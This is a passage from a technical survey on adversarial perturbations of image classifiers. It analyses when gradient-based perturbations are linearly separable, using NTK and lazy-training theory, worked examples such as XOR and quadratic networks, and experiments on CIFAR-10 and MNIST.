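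For orthogonal inputs the extra term is negligible. For two inputs of length √d at 60 degrees, it is about 14 per cent as long as the first term, and at 30 degrees about 22 per cent. Both terms grow with T, so the extra term cannot be part of a remainder of order 1. The main conclusion still holds. Because the gradient of Φ is a combination of xₖ and x, the perturbation is still a weighted sum of training inputs, with somewhat different weights, plus a multiple of the attacked image.

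### When the second classifier agrees with the first

The next question is whether a second network g, trained only on perturbations with random target labels, classifies a clean input z in the same way as the first network f. Theorem 3.4 of Kumano and colleagues answers it for the identity loss with two functions:

f̂(z) = (1/n) Σₖ yₖ Φ(xₖ, z)⟨xₖ, z⟩,

ĝ(z) = (1/n²) Σⱼ Φ(rⱼ, z) Σₖ yₖ Φ(xⱼ, xₖ)⟨xₖ, z⟩.

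The function f̂ is what the first network has learned from the images, and ĝ is what the second has learned from the perturbations rⱼ. With high probability the two networks give z the same label if, up to constants and logarithms,

1. |f̂(z)| is larger than 1 + 1/T,
2. |ĝ(z)| is larger than 1/T + (√d/ε)(1/T′ + 1/√n), and
3. f̂(z) and ĝ(z) have the same sign.

In the first two conditions, the 1/T and 1/T′ terms are noise from the random functions that the two networks computed before training, which matter less the longer training lasts. The 1/√n term is noise from the random target labels. The second network's biases respond to any imbalance between +1 and −1 labels, which shrinks only as 1/√n relative to the size of the data set. A larger perturbation length ε reduces the 1/T′ and 1/√n noise but not the 1/T noise, because the first network's random part is already in the perturbations.

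Theorem 3.5 covers the original experiment, in which the second network is trained on whole adversarial examples. The randomly labelled images add noise, and the 1/√n term can grow to order d/√n before it is multiplied by √d/ε, so this version needs more data.

The third condition is the hardest to interpret, but a simple rule guarantees it for inputs of length √d. For these inputs, Φ ranges from ¼ for opposite pairs to ½ for identical ones, so the weights on the contributions yₖ⟨xₖ, z⟩ differ by at most a factor of two. If the contributions of one sign total more than twice those of the other in magnitude, f̂(z) and ĝ(z) both have the sign of the larger total. Raw photographs tend to break this rule because their inner products are all positive. One class therefore supplies all the positive contributions and the other all the negative ones, and the two totals nearly cancel. Subtracting the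 average image first makes the rule easier to satisfy.

In their main experiment, Kumano and colleagues drew 1,000 inputs from two Gaussian distributions in 100 dimensions, with every coordinate shifted by 0.3 towards the input's class. The networks had 100 hidden units and trained for 1,000 steps, and the perturbations had length 0.01. The second network was trained only on the perturbations. Its predictions on the clean inputs came closer to the first network's as the dimension rose, and greater width made the agreement more stable. They ran similar tests on the digits 1 and 2 from MNIST, and on T-shirts and ankle boots from Fashion-MNIST.

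The Gaussian task suits the theory well. The best classifier is linear, and its weight vector points along the difference between the class means, which is almost exactly the direction of the data part. Its accuracy rises from 83 per cent in 10 dimensions to 99.9 per cent in 100, so part of the improvement with dimension comes from the task getting easier.

These networks are also far narrower than the width assumption requires. At learning rates of 0.1 or 1, 1,000 steps give each network a training time of at least 100, which would require about 400 million hidden units, but the networks have only 100. The agreement in the experiments is therefore good evidence that perturbation learning works in small networks, but weaker evidence that the lazy regime explains it.

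### Orthogonal data and feature learning

In their earlier theoretical paper, the source of the accuracies in the table, Kumano and colleagues reached a similar conclusion for networks of any width by restricting the data instead. They used leaky ReLU units, which multiply negative numbers by a small slope γ instead of setting them to zero, and let training run forever on an exponential or logistic loss. Their tools come from the theory of feature learning. A theorem by Frei and colleagues shows that if the training inputs are nearly orthogonal, such a network ends up with a linear decision boundary, given by the sign of

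Σₖ λₖyₖ⟨xₖ, z⟩

with positive weights λₖ.

Kumano and colleagues perturb each image straight towards this boundary rather than along the network's own gradient. Every perturbation is then the same vector, Σλₖyₖxₖ scaled to length ε, with a sign that depends on the target. The perturbations are trivially separable because they all lie on one line. When the second network trains on perturbed images with random targets, its boundary combines the effect of the mislabelled images with the original boundary. As n and d grow, the original boundary determines the second network's prediction for most test inputs. The exceptions are inputs that closely resemble a few training images and have little in common with the rest.

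"Nearly orthogonal" is a strict condition here. For inputs of equal length, the cosine between any two may be at most γ³/(3n). Random directions in 3,072 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.018, so even with a slope γ close to 1, the condition fails beyond about 18 inputs. The perturbation length must also scale as √(d/n), whereas attackers in practice use lengths that scale as √d. The later theorem on wide networks removes both restrictions.

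In an experiment on synthetic data in the earlier paper, Kumano and colleagues trained a network on vectors of uniform noise with random labels, so that there was no general rule to learn. They added its perturbations to 10,000 fresh noise vectors and trained a second network on the perturbed vectors. The second network gave 63 per cent of the original training vectors their original random labels in 100 dimensions, 80 per cent in 1,000 and 99 per cent in 10,000. Without the perturbations, it stayed at about 50 per cent. The second network had never seen the original vectors, so the perturbations must have contained the labels that the first network had memorised, which were specific to that training set rather than features of a class.

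The same procedure worked less well with real images. Networks trained on perturbed noise classified 28 to 33 per cent of MNIST digits and 26 to 30 per cent of Fashion-MNIST items correctly, depending on the attack, but did no better than guessing on CIFAR-10.

More recent papers study, in simpler settings, how perturbations affect a classifier trained on them. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026) derives the best linear classifier for adversarially perturbed data. This classifier differs from the best one for clean data by terms that depend on the geometry of the perturbation, and these terms can raise accuracy for some groups and lower it for others. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026) uses linear classifiers to generate perturbations that keep deep networks from learning useful features.

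### How the separating vector changes

Each part of the gradient suggests a candidate separating vector, Wᵀa for the random part and Σyₖxₖ for the data part. For untargeted perturbations, both vectors need a minus sign. The calculation is easiest for orthogonal inputs of length √d.

On two such inputs, the values entering a hidden unit each have variance 2, half from the weights and half from the bias. The two inputs share the bias, so the values have a correlation of ½, which corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees. By the half-circle argument used earlier for the angles between gradients, a unit is active on both inputs with probability (180 − 60)/360, or ⅓. It is active on any given input with probability ½. So Φ is ⅓ between different training inputs and ½ between an input and itself.

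Because the inputs are orthogonal, each labelled input yₖxₖ has an inner product of d with Σyₖxₖ. The inner product of Σyₖxₖ with the data part at any training input is therefore

(T/n) · d · ((n − 1)/3 + ½) = Td(⅓ + 1/(6n)).

This value is positive for every input and any labelling, including a random one. It is also positive for any loss the theorem covers, because these losses give every example a positive weight. At new inputs of the same length, the value is also close to Td/3.

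The random part also affects whether Σyₖxₖ separates the actual perturbations. Its inner product with Σyₖxₖ has mean zero and standard deviation √(n/2). With n = 1,000 and d = 3,072, the standard deviation is about 22, while the data part contributes about 1,024T. The following table uses these values and the identity loss.

| Training time T | Rise in yf(x) on training data | Length of random part | Length of data part | Separating vectors |
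|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.71 | 0 | Wᵀa |
| 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.71 | 0.06 | Wᵀa and Σyₖxₖ |
| 1.2 | 1.8 | 0.71 | 0.70 | Wᵀa and Σyₖxₖ |
| 3 | 4.6 | 0.71 | 1.75 | Wᵀa and Σyₖxₖ |

The data vector starts to separate the perturbations almost at once, long before the data part of the gradient becomes longer than the random part. The random vector, Wᵀa, also continues to separate them long after the network has fitted the data, because it is random relative to the images and so nearly perpendicular to the data part. At T = 3, the data part typically changes the inner product with Wᵀa by only about 0.03, compared with a starting value of ½. Wᵀa stops separating the perturbations at around T = 50 if this change lowers the inner product, and never stops if the change raises it. The perturbations therefore remain linearly separable throughout this example, even though the dominant part of the gradient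 changes from a random vector to a sum of images.

Under the identity loss, training moves the hidden weights in directions that are set by the images and unrelated to Wᵀa, so the worst case that the proof of Theorem 3.6 allows for does not arise here.

The logistic loss does create a link, because it gives more weight to the examples that the untrained network got wrong and so removes some of the network's initial random function. If every example ends with about the same value of yf(x), the inner product with Wᵀa falls by about n/(3d). The reduction is 0.11 for 1,000 inputs. For 3,072 inputs, the most that can be orthogonal in this dimension, it is ⅓, which still leaves an inner product of about 0.17.

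That upper limit on n also restricts what the example shows, since a hyperplane is expected to exist for at most d training inputs. The more informative result is that the same explicit vector works for new inputs, even when there are far more than d of them.

With correlated inputs, the weighted sum in Theorem 3.3 gives a more general condition. The inner product of the data vector Σyₖxₖ with the data part at x is (T/n) times the sum of Φ(x, xₖ)·yₖ⟨xₖ, Σyⱼxⱼ⟩, and the weights Φ again differ by at most a factor of two. The data vector therefore separates the data parts if the positive values of yₖ⟨xₖ, Σyⱼxⱼ⟩ add up to more than twice the total absolute value of the negative ones. This requires the data vector to be a reasonably good linear classifier of the training images. The theorem omits the terms from switching units, which could change the result in close cases.

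A linear classifier can therefore perfectly separate targeted perturbations computed before or after the network is trained, but the two resulting hyperplanes classify clean images differently. The first largely reproduces the guesses of an untrained network. The second classifies an image by comparing it with the training images of each class, which is how a classifier trained on labels that look wrong to a person can learn to label clean images correctly.

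The data part also helps explain why perturbations transfer. Two networks trained on the same images from different random weights have nearly perpendicular random parts but the same data part. In the example at T = 3, the cosine between their gradients at the same input is about 0.86, compared with close to zero before training.

### Computing perturbations without training a network

If the data part depends only on the training set and the architecture, an attacker should be able to calculate it without access to the network. Tsilivis and Kempe (2022) did this in *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?* In the infinite-width limit, the NTK gives a formula for the trained network's average output at any time during training. They differentiated the formula with respect to the input and took a signed step. Because they differentiated the kernel itself, their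 gradient includes the term from switching units.

The attack was tested on two-layer networks with 1,000 and 10,000 hidden units, trained to distinguish cars from aeroplanes in CIFAR-10 using 5,000 images of each, and on networks trained on MNIST. The kernel's gradients aligned closely with the networks' own throughout training. Kernel perturbations reduced the networks' accuracy about as much as the networks' own perturbations did, eventually to zero. The gradients of networks with different random weights clustered around the kernel's.

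When comparing gradients, Tsilivis and Kempe subtracted the network's initial output, which removes the random part. The close match therefore confirms the formula for the data part but does not show how large that part is relative to the random one. The fall in accuracy is more direct evidence that the data part dominated in these networks by the end of training.

Tsilivis and Kempe then split the perturbations into components. The kernel's values at all pairs of training inputs form a matrix, and each eigenvector of this matrix contributes one function to the trained network's output. They treat each function as a feature. They call a feature useful if it classifies new images better than guessing, and robust if an FGSM attack aimed at that feature alone leaves its accuracy clearly above zero. In the two-class case, the gradient of the output is the sum of the features' gradients.

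The features with the largest eigenvalues tended to be robust and looked similar across seven kernels for different architectures. For a picture of a car, the fourth feature seemed to capture the dominant colour and the fifth horizontal edges. Many features with smaller eigenvalues predicted the class but stopped doing so under attack, and these looked like noise to a person. The experiments of Ilyas and colleagues show the effect of non-robust features indirectly, but with this method researchers can examine each one.

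However, discarding the non-robust features did not produce a robust classifier. Keeping only the most robust features gave some robustness on cars and aeroplanes, but on the ten MNIST digits, Tsilivis and Kempe could not reach useful accuracy without losing robustness.

The eigenvalues also determine how the data part changes with time. Under the squared loss that they used, an eigenvector with eigenvalue μ enters the output with a weight proportional to

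(1 − e^(−μt))/μ,

where t is the training time multiplied by the learning rate. Early in training this is close to t for every eigenvector, so all examples have equal weight, as under the identity loss, and the data part is close to a multiple of Σyₖxₖ if Φ varies little. Later it levels off at 1/μ, first for the large eigenvalues and much later for the small ones. Long training therefore shifts the data part away from the plain sum of labelled images and towards the non-robust features. The weight of an individual example can even change sign if the network overshoots its label, which cannot happen under the losses in Kumano and colleagues' theorem. The argument that Σyₖxₖ separates the perturbations relies on those weights being positive.

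## When does linear separability fail?

With two classes, the perturbations are linearly separable when all the input gradients lie strictly on one side of a hyperplane through the origin. By Paul Gordan's theorem of 1873, separability fails exactly when some weighted sum of the gradients is zero, with non-negative weights that are not all zero. No vector can then have a positive inner product with every gradient, because the same weighted sum of those inner products would also be zero.

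Finding such weights would prove that no separating hyperplane exists. The published experiments all fit classifiers instead, so a drop in accuracy suggests that gradients cancel but doesn't prove it.

### A larger learning rate

Zhang and colleagues repeated their main experiment with a learning rate of 0.1 instead of 0.001. The linear classifiers no longer fitted the one-step perturbations perfectly, and the fit got worse as training went on. They still fitted the perturbations better than they fitted the images. The size of the drop in fit appears only in a plot.

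A two-layer network could still fit the perturbations perfectly, but this would be weak evidence that they have a simple structure. With 1,000 hidden units, such a network has about three million weights, enough to memorise 50,000 arbitrary labels.

Zhang and colleagues offer two explanations for the drop. One is that the weights have moved far from their initial values. The other is that the last-layer error, the predicted class probabilities minus the one-hot true label, becomes less informative and less separable as the network learns the labels. At the start of training, the network's outputs are random, so the label is the only signal in the error.

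Zhang and colleagues tested the second explanation by changing the softmax temperature. Softmax turns the network's raw class scores, called logits, into probabilities. Dividing the logits by a larger temperature before applying softmax makes the probabilities more even. They trained the network as usual and changed the temperature only when computing the perturbations. Raising the temperature from 1 to 10 made the perturbations easier to separate.

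### The last-layer error always reveals the class

The error is negative only at the true class, however small the loss becomes, so the errors themselves remain perfectly separable throughout training.

However, their margin can shrink. The margin here is the gap between the true class's entry and the next lowest entry in an error vector scaled to length 1. With ten classes, the gap is 1.05 when the nine wrong classes share the remaining probability evenly. It falls as that probability concentrates on one wrong class, but never below 1/√2, or about 0.71.

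For example, suppose the true class has a logit of 12, one similar class has 4 and the other eight have 0.

| | T = 1 | T = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Total probability of wrong classes | 0.04% | 74% |
| Share of it on the similar class | 87% | 16% |
| Gap in the normalised error | 0.77 | 1.05 |

To see how this affects the perturbation, let y be the true class and q_k the share of the wrong probability that falls on class k. The perturbation is then a positive multiple of

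Σ q_k∇f_k(x) − ∇f_y(x), summed over the wrong classes,

where f_k is the logit of class k. At a high temperature, the first term averages nine gradients, which evens out their differences. At a low temperature, it can be almost entirely the gradient of one class.

This can reduce a linear classifier's margin by up to a third. In a wide, randomly initialised two-layer network, the reduction would be harmless because the relevant inner products are about 20 standard deviations above zero. It matters only if the gradients at different images already agree poorly. The improvement at temperature T = 10 is therefore consistent with separable errors and gradients that no longer agree well. With two classes, changing the temperature affects only the length of a perturbation.

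### Could differences in length explain the drop?

In the example above, raising the temperature makes the error about 1,900 times larger. With plain gradient steps, a confidently classified image therefore gets a much shorter perturbation than an uncertain one. These differences in length can slow the fitting without affecting separability.

Unequal perturbation lengths are an unlikely but possible explanation for the result at learning rate 0.1. Signed steps would rule it out, because they give every perturbation the same length. In their 2022 preprint, Zhang and colleagues say their experiments use one-step FGSM, but they also use that name for the unsigned step. In the conference version, most runs with a stated budget limit the change to each colour value separately, and attacks under such a limit normally use a signed step. Neither version states whether the run at learning rate 0.1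 used one.

Rounding could affect signed steps too. In 32-bit arithmetic, the true class's predicted probability rounds to exactly 1 when the wrong classes' combined probability is below about 6 × 10⁻⁸, which requires a lead of about 17 in the logits. The error at the true class is then zero, so that class's gradient drops out of the perturbation. At T = 10 the same lead shrinks to 1.7, and the probability no longer rounds to 1. Whether any images reached a lead of 17 depends on how confident the network became.

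### Changes in the kernel during training

In *Rethinking Adversarial Training with Neural Tangent Kernel*, Li, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a very similar network, a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with the same initial learning rate (0.1), batch size, cropping and flipping. After every epoch, they computed the network's NTK on 500 images. The kernel changed quickly at first, but between about the 10th and the 100th epoch it barely changed from one epoch to the next.

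Training in that period resembles lazy training, but around a kernel the network has already learned. Theorem 3.6 of Zhang and colleagues requires the weights to stay near their random starting values, so it does not apply to that period. The measurements also compare consecutive epochs, and small changes can add up over 90 epochs.

If Zhang and colleagues' network behaved the same way, any loss of separability after the tenth epoch came while its kernel was changing slowly. The input gradients can still change during this period. Even with a fixed kernel, longer training brings in features with smaller eigenvalues, many of which look like noise. The gradients of such features may agree less from one image to the next. The loss also falls, which can concentrate the errors. The kernel measurements are therefore compatible with both explanations.

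### Many steps and adversarially trained networks

Zhang and colleagues also attacked the final networks with 5, 10 and 100 steps of PGD at a budget of 8/255. The number of steps made little difference to how well a linear classifier fitted the perturbations. The classifier always fitted them better than it fitted the images, though not perfectly on CIFAR-10.

The smallest number of steps they tried was five, which may already be enough for the attack to converge. If the steps are 2/255 each, as in their adversarial training, four steps in a constant direction reach the edge of the budget. The comparison is therefore better evidence about adding steps to a multi-step attack than about going from one step to several.

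They made the same comparison for a network they had trained adversarially with seven PGD steps per image. On CIFAR-10, its perturbations were considerably easier to separate than the ordinary network's. In the conference version, they also tracked the separability of multi-step perturbations over the course of adversarial training and saw a similar pattern. Zhang and colleagues suggest that adversarial training leaves a larger loss and therefore a larger last-layer error, which has much the same effect as a higher temperature. PGD with an ℓ∞ budget normally uses only the sign of each gradient, so the error's larger size should not matter, but a more even spread of the error over the wrong classes could still make the perturbations easier to separate.

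Another possibility is that adversarial training makes the gradients agree more. *Evolution of Neural Tangent Kernels under Benign and Adversarial Training* (Loo, Hasani and colleagues, 2022) compares how the kernel changes under benign and adversarial training. According to Li and colleagues' summary, adversarial training brings the kernel to a different endpoint much faster, and the new kernel keeps some of the network's robustness. Its eigenvectors also correspond to features that look more meaningful to people. Such features could give images of the same class more similar gradients, but neither group measured gradient agreement.

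### Why CIFAR-100 is a weak test

The preprint, unlike the conference version, reports that linear classifiers reached 100 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-100, a similar data set with 100 classes, for the perturbations of both the ordinary and the adversarially trained network. This seems surprising, because CIFAR-100 is the harder data set. Linear classifiers also fitted its images better than those of CIFAR-10. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is because a linear classifier for 100 classes has ten times as many weights.

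A capacity calculation supports them. Cover's limit of two points per dimension applies to two equally common labels, and the limit is higher when one label is rare. Suppose a fraction ρ of randomly placed Gaussian points belongs to a class, and a linear classifier has to separate that class from the rest. In high dimension, the largest possible number of points per dimension is

1 / min over t of [ρ·E(t − z)₊² + (1 − ρ)·E(z − t)₊²],

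where z is a standard normal number and the subscript + replaces negative values by zero. For ρ = ½, the best threshold is t = 0 and the formula gives Cover's 2. For one class in ten it gives about 3.9, and for one class in a hundred about 19.

CIFAR-100 has as many training images per dimension as CIFAR-10, about 16. This is far above the limit for separating one class in ten from the rest, but below the limit for one in a hundred. A linear classifier could therefore separate all 100 classes even if the perturbations pointed in unrelated directions and had random labels. Fifty steps of fitting might not find such a classifier, so the perfect fit is some evidence that the perturbations are easy to classify, but much weaker evidence than a perfect fit on CIFAR-10. Accuracy on the perturbations of test images would be more informative.

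### Networks whose gradients cancel

In some exact examples, separability fails completely. One is the even half of a ReLU network, described earlier, whose gradients at x and −x are opposite. Replacing the ReLU with z² gives another even function, and we can work out exactly when separability fails for it.

With this activation, the network computes f(x) = xᵀMx, where M is the symmetric matrix WᵀAW and A is the diagonal matrix of readout weights. Its input gradient is 2Mx. Because M is symmetric, ⟨v, Mx⟩ = ⟨Mv, x⟩. If M is also invertible, Mv can be any vector, so the gradients lie on one side of a hyperplane exactly when the inputs do.

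Separability then depends only on where the inputs lie, not on their labels or what the network has learned. Raw photographs have no negative pixel values, so they all lie on one side of a hyperplane and their perturbations are separable. Subtracting the average image makes the inputs sum to zero, so their perturbations are inseparable by Gordan's theorem with equal weights. For n Gaussian inputs in d dimensions, this network's gradients are no easier to separate than random directions, and Wendel's theorem gives the exact probability of separability, which falls to one half at n = 2d.

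Dohmatob and Bietti studied quadratic networks at several stages of training, with Gaussian inputs and a quadratic target xᵀBx plus a constant. When the width is at least d, a network trained on unlimited data learns B exactly, so its gradient is 2Bx. At random initialisation and under lazy training, the output of a wide quadratic network is still a quadratic function of its input. If the matrices defining these functions are invertible, the perturbations also stop being separable at around 2d points. So even when the weights stay close to their random initialisation, separability requires an activation function that gives the gradients a shared direction, as the ReLU does.

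Dohmatob and Bietti measured robustness by the average squared length of the network's input gradient relative to that of the target function. For the fully trained network, this measure and the relative test error add up to 1 in the limit of large width and dimension. For example, if all the eigenvalues of B are equal and the width is d/2, both are one half. A narrower network is less sensitive because it has learned less of the target function. In lazily trained networks, the random function left over from initialisation reduces robustness but does not change the test error.

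Separability depends on the direction of gradients, so results about their length need not imply anything about it. The original law of robustness for two-layer networks, a conjecture that Bubeck and colleagues partly proved in 2021, concerns how steep a network must be somewhere if it fits noisy data with a limited number of hidden units. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (2026) addresses the same subject without requiring the weights to stay near their initial values. A lower bound on the steepest gradient can hold whether the gradients all point the same way or cancel out.

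### A task whose perturbations copy the data

The function f(x) = x₁x₂ gives an even simpler example. We label each of the four points (1, 1), (−1, −1), (1, −1) and (−1, 1) with the sign of the product of its coordinates. This is the XOR problem, which no linear classifier can solve, even with a bias term. The function f classifies all four points correctly.

Its gradient is (x₂, x₁), which is (1, 1) at the first point and (−1, −1) at the second. These cancel, so the perturbations are not separable. Multiplying by the label and by the factor 1 − s(1), or about 0.27, gives the perturbations themselves:

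| Input | Label | Perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | +1 | (−0.27, −0.27) |
| (−1, −1) | +1 | (0.27, 0.27) |
| (1, −1) | −1 | (−0.27, 0.27) |
| (−1, 1) | −1 | (0.27, −0.27) |

Every perturbation is −0.27 times its input, so the attack pushes all four points towards the origin. The perturbations form a smaller, reflected copy of the data, so they are exactly as hard to classify. Signed steps and further small steps point in the same directions, so they do not make the perturbations easier to classify. The finding that perturbations are easier to classify than the original inputs therefore holds for the networks in the experiments, but not for every trained network.

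A ReLU network with four hidden units can represent a similar function, ½(|x₁ + x₂| − |x₁ − x₂|), which has the same sign as x₁x₂ wherever the product is nonzero. Its weight vectors are (1, 1), (−1, −1), (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The readout weights are ½ for the first two and −½ for the last two, so the shared direction Wᵀa is zero.

If a direction v has a positive inner product with the gradient throughout a region, then f must increase along every line in direction v inside that region. This is impossible if the positive class lies between two parts of the negative class along such a line, because f would have to rise and then fall. Separability on a data set is a weaker condition, because it concerns only the gradients at the data points. Still, when one class surrounds the other, the gradients tend to point inwards from every direction and cancel.

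### Signed steps, many steps and deep networks

Zhang and colleagues' proof covers one plain step on a two-layer network. The calculation given earlier extends it to signed steps on an untrained network, but that calculation relies on the active and inactive parts being independent, which is no longer true after training.

With several plain gradient steps and a Euclidean budget, the final perturbation is a sum of positive multiples of −y∇f at the points the attack visits. Pulling the result back into the ball only shortens it. If Wᵀa has a positive inner product with the gradient at every visited point, −Wᵀa therefore separates the final perturbations as well. However, the theorem assumes that the inputs are independent of the weights, and every point after the first depends on W. Bounds that hold throughout a small ball, like Bubeck and colleagues' bound on the change in the gradient, could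 extend the argument to these points for random networks. An ℓ∞ budget needs a different argument, because pulling a point back into the ball changes the perturbation's direction.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the theorem could extend to deep networks, since these are also nearly linear in the input around their initialisation. But the gradients at different inputs can still point in different directions, so the extension also requires a direction that they share. The obvious candidate is the product of all the weight matrices, which is the network with its ReLUs removed. Each hidden layer switches off half its units, which multiplies the cosine between this vector and an input gradient by 1/√2.

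The average of the gradients is a better candidate. In a very wide fully connected network, one can calculate its angle to each gradient layer by layer, using the arc-cosine formulas. The table gives the results for a large set of perpendicular inputs.

| Hidden layers | Cosine with the product of the weight matrices | Cosine with the average gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
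| 3 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| 12 | 0.016 | 0.15 |

With 12 hidden layers, the product of the weight matrices does no better than a random direction in 3,072 dimensions, but the average gradient still does clearly better. Inputs become more similar as they pass through a random ReLU network, so their gradients agree more in the later layers than the product of the weight matrices suggests. A proof for deep networks would probably need a data-dependent vector such as the average gradient.

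The experiments described earlier, with an untrained ResNet-18 and one trained at the small learning rate, support separability in deep networks near initialisation. These networks also have skip connections and normalisation layers, which the calculation leaves out. For multi-step attacks, the evidence comes from fully trained networks and from networks during adversarial training. The multi-step perturbations were easier to classify than the images, but not always perfectly separable.

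### Separability can survive feature learning

Feature learning is neither necessary nor sufficient for separability to fail. *Feature Learning in Linear-Width Two-Layer Networks* (2026) points out that a network with a fixed random first layer learns no features. Yet changing only its readout weights can cancel the network's linear half and leave an even function, as shown earlier. Conversely, a network can learn features while part of its initial weights stays unchanged.

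Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, assume that all the data lie in a linear subspace that leaves ℓ of the d dimensions unused. Each gradient step changes a hidden unit's weights by a combination of training inputs, so the weights' components in the unused dimensions keep their random initial values throughout training, however far the other components move.

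Melamed and colleagues train only the hidden weights and fix each readout weight at +1/√m or −1/√m. They prove that, with high probability, the part of the input gradient in the unused dimensions has length at least √(kℓ/(2md)), where k is the number of active units. They also find that a step along one direction, the projection of the shared direction Wᵀa onto the unused dimensions, flips the prediction at any given input in the subspace. The sign and length of the step depend on the output. This second result requires ℓ to be at least 32(m − 1)·log(m²d). With 3,072 input dimensions, of which the data use 216, that allows at most eight hidden units.

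For separability, the same setting gives a result without this limit on width. The units that are active on an input in the subspace depend only on the trained components of the weights. Training never uses the untrained components, so they remain Gaussian and independent of everything the network has learned. The argument for a random network therefore applies again, with ℓ in place of d. Let v be the projection of the initial Wᵀa onto the unused dimensions. At any fixed input in the subspace,

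P(⟨v, ∇f(x)⟩ ≤ 0) ≤ ½·(1 − k/m)^(ℓ/2).

If half the units are active on every image, 43 unused dimensions are enough for −v to separate 50,000 plain one-step perturbations with less than a 1 per cent chance of failure. If only a tenth are active, 280 unused dimensions are enough. The bound holds after any amount of training and for any labels, including random ones, because it does not require the weights to stay close to their initial values.

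Real images only approximately satisfy the assumption. Melamed and colleagues found that 216 directions account for 95 per cent of the variance in CIFAR-10. The images vary slightly in the remaining directions, so training changes the weights there, but only weakly. The random initial weights that remain may therefore be one reason why perturbations stay easy to classify after ordinary training. The two-dimensional XOR example has no unused dimensions, so training need not leave any random initial weights in place.

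Weight decay, or ℓ2 regularisation, shrinks these leftover weights. With step size η and strength λ, each training step multiplies them by 1 − ηλ. At a common strength of 0.0005, 100 epochs of 391 steps reduce them to 14 per cent of their initial size at a learning rate of 0.1, but only to 98 per cent at 0.001. If the data lie exactly in a subspace, this shrinkage does not affect the separability of plain steps, because every inner product keeps its sign. Otherwise, learned gradients can more easily outweigh the smaller random part. Zhang and colleagues do not report whether they used weight decay, so it is only a possible contributor to the drop at the larger learning rate.

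Starting with smaller weights has a similar effect. Melamed and colleagues trained three-layer networks on MNIST digits projected onto a 32-dimensional subspace, dividing the initial first-layer weights by increasing factors. Smaller initial weights made the networks harder to fool with unrestricted perturbations and with perturbations outside the subspace, but barely changed their robustness to perturbations inside it.

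In the limit of very small initial weights, the random part disappears. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) describes an earlier finding that the first-layer weights of such ReLU networks align with a few directions determined by the training data, regardless of width. Every input gradient is then a combination of those directions. If the directions, each multiplied by its readout weight, all lie on one side of a hyperplane through the origin, so do the gradients. In the four-unit XOR network, the gradients sum to zero, so separability fails.

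## Do separable perturbations amount to a shift in the data distribution?

A hyperplane that separates one set of perturbations may reflect only that set. If it also separates perturbations not used to fit it, it describes a general effect of the attack on the data. Zhang and colleagues tested this by fitting linear classifiers to perturbations of CIFAR-10's training images and applying them to perturbations of the test images, made with the same network and the test images' own labels. For the ResNet-18 trained at the small learning rate, the classifiers did well on the test perturbations at every snapshot. They did less well at the larger learning rate.

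For an untrained two-layer network, Theorem 3.1 predicts this result, because the vector −Wᵀa does not depend on the data. Zhang and colleagues conclude that one-step attacks "inject a distributional perturbation to the original data distribution". They do not define the phrase, but it can be defined exactly for two classes.

### How the attack moves the two classes

The attack replaces each pair (x, y) with (x + ηr, y), where r depends on the label as well as the input. Averaging r over each class shows how the class means move:

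- the mean of class +1 moves by −η times the average of (1 − s(f))∇f over that class
- the mean of class −1 moves by +η times the average of s(f)∇f over that class.

If every input gradient has a positive inner product with Wᵀa, the mean of class +1 moves against Wᵀa and the mean of class −1 moves along it. The converse does not hold, because both means can move this way while many individual points move the opposite way. Separability is the stronger property, since it requires every point to move in its class's direction.

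The size of the shift is easiest to calculate for isotropic inputs, which point in all directions equally, with labels chosen by coin toss. The two classes have the same input distribution, and the weights 1 − s(f) and s(f) add up to 1. The gap between the class means therefore changes by exactly −η times the average gradient, which is ½Wᵀa for an untrained ReLU network. Before the attack, the inner product of an input with Wᵀa has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in both classes. After a step of size 1, the class means of this inner product are half a standard deviation apart.

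A covariate shift changes the inputs but not the probability of each label given the input, whereas a concept shift changes that probability. The attack in this example causes a concept shift, because a clean input gives no information about its label, but after the attack an input whose inner product with Wᵀa is −1 has label +1 with a probability of about 61 per cent. A universal perturbation, by contrast, adds the same vector to every input, so the gap between the class means stays the same.

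This description needs a qualification for photographs, because a person still sees a cat in an attacked picture of a cat, so the rule that connects visible content to labels does not change. The attack instead changes the association between the label and a direction that people do not notice, and this direction differs from one untrained network to another.

The shift is hard to see without the labels. In the isotropic example, the variance of the inputs along Wᵀa rises from 1 to about 1.18. In a sample of 50,000 inputs with 3,072 dimensions, chance produces directions with a variance of about 1.56. Someone with the attacked inputs but without the labels or the weights therefore could not find the shifted direction by looking for the one with the largest variance.

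### Separating the adversarial examples themselves

The separability theorems concern the perturbations r, whereas a network receives the adversarial examples x + ηr. Zhang and colleagues' Corollary 3.4.1 covers the examples when d is larger than some polynomial in n. The proof removes from Wᵀa its components along the n inputs. The remaining vector v′, with a minus sign, is perpendicular to every clean input, so

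⟨v′, yᵢ(xᵢ + ηrᵢ)⟩ = η⟨v′, yᵢrᵢ⟩,

and only the perturbation matters. (The published corollary omits the label yᵢ from the inequality, but the result needs it.) The data leave the d − n dimensions perpendicular to all the inputs unused, so the earlier argument about unused dimensions applies here too.

About 40 such dimensions are enough, so d only has to exceed n by about 40. But when n is at most d, any labelling of linearly independent examples is separable anyway. The corollary adds an explicit vector v′, but v′ depends on the training inputs, so it may not classify new examples correctly.

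Zhang and colleagues remark that such a v′ may not exist when n is larger than d, and they suggest a larger step, η = d^(1/4). The perturbation is then still small, of order d^(−1/4) relative to the input, but its effect along Wᵀa is larger than a typical input's by a factor of order d^(1/4). They conclude only that the examples "may still be linearly separable".

For CIFAR-10's dimension, d^(1/4) is about 7.4. In the isotropic example, −Wᵀa classifies an adversarial example correctly when

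η(1 − s(yf(x)))/2 > y⟨Wᵀa, x⟩.

If the factor 1 − s(yf(x)) were always ½, this would hold for 60 per cent of examples at η = 1 and 97 per cent at η = 7.4. The factor is smaller for inputs that the network already classifies correctly with confidence, and the right-hand side tends to be largest for those inputs. Including this effect lowers the 97 per cent to about 89 per cent.

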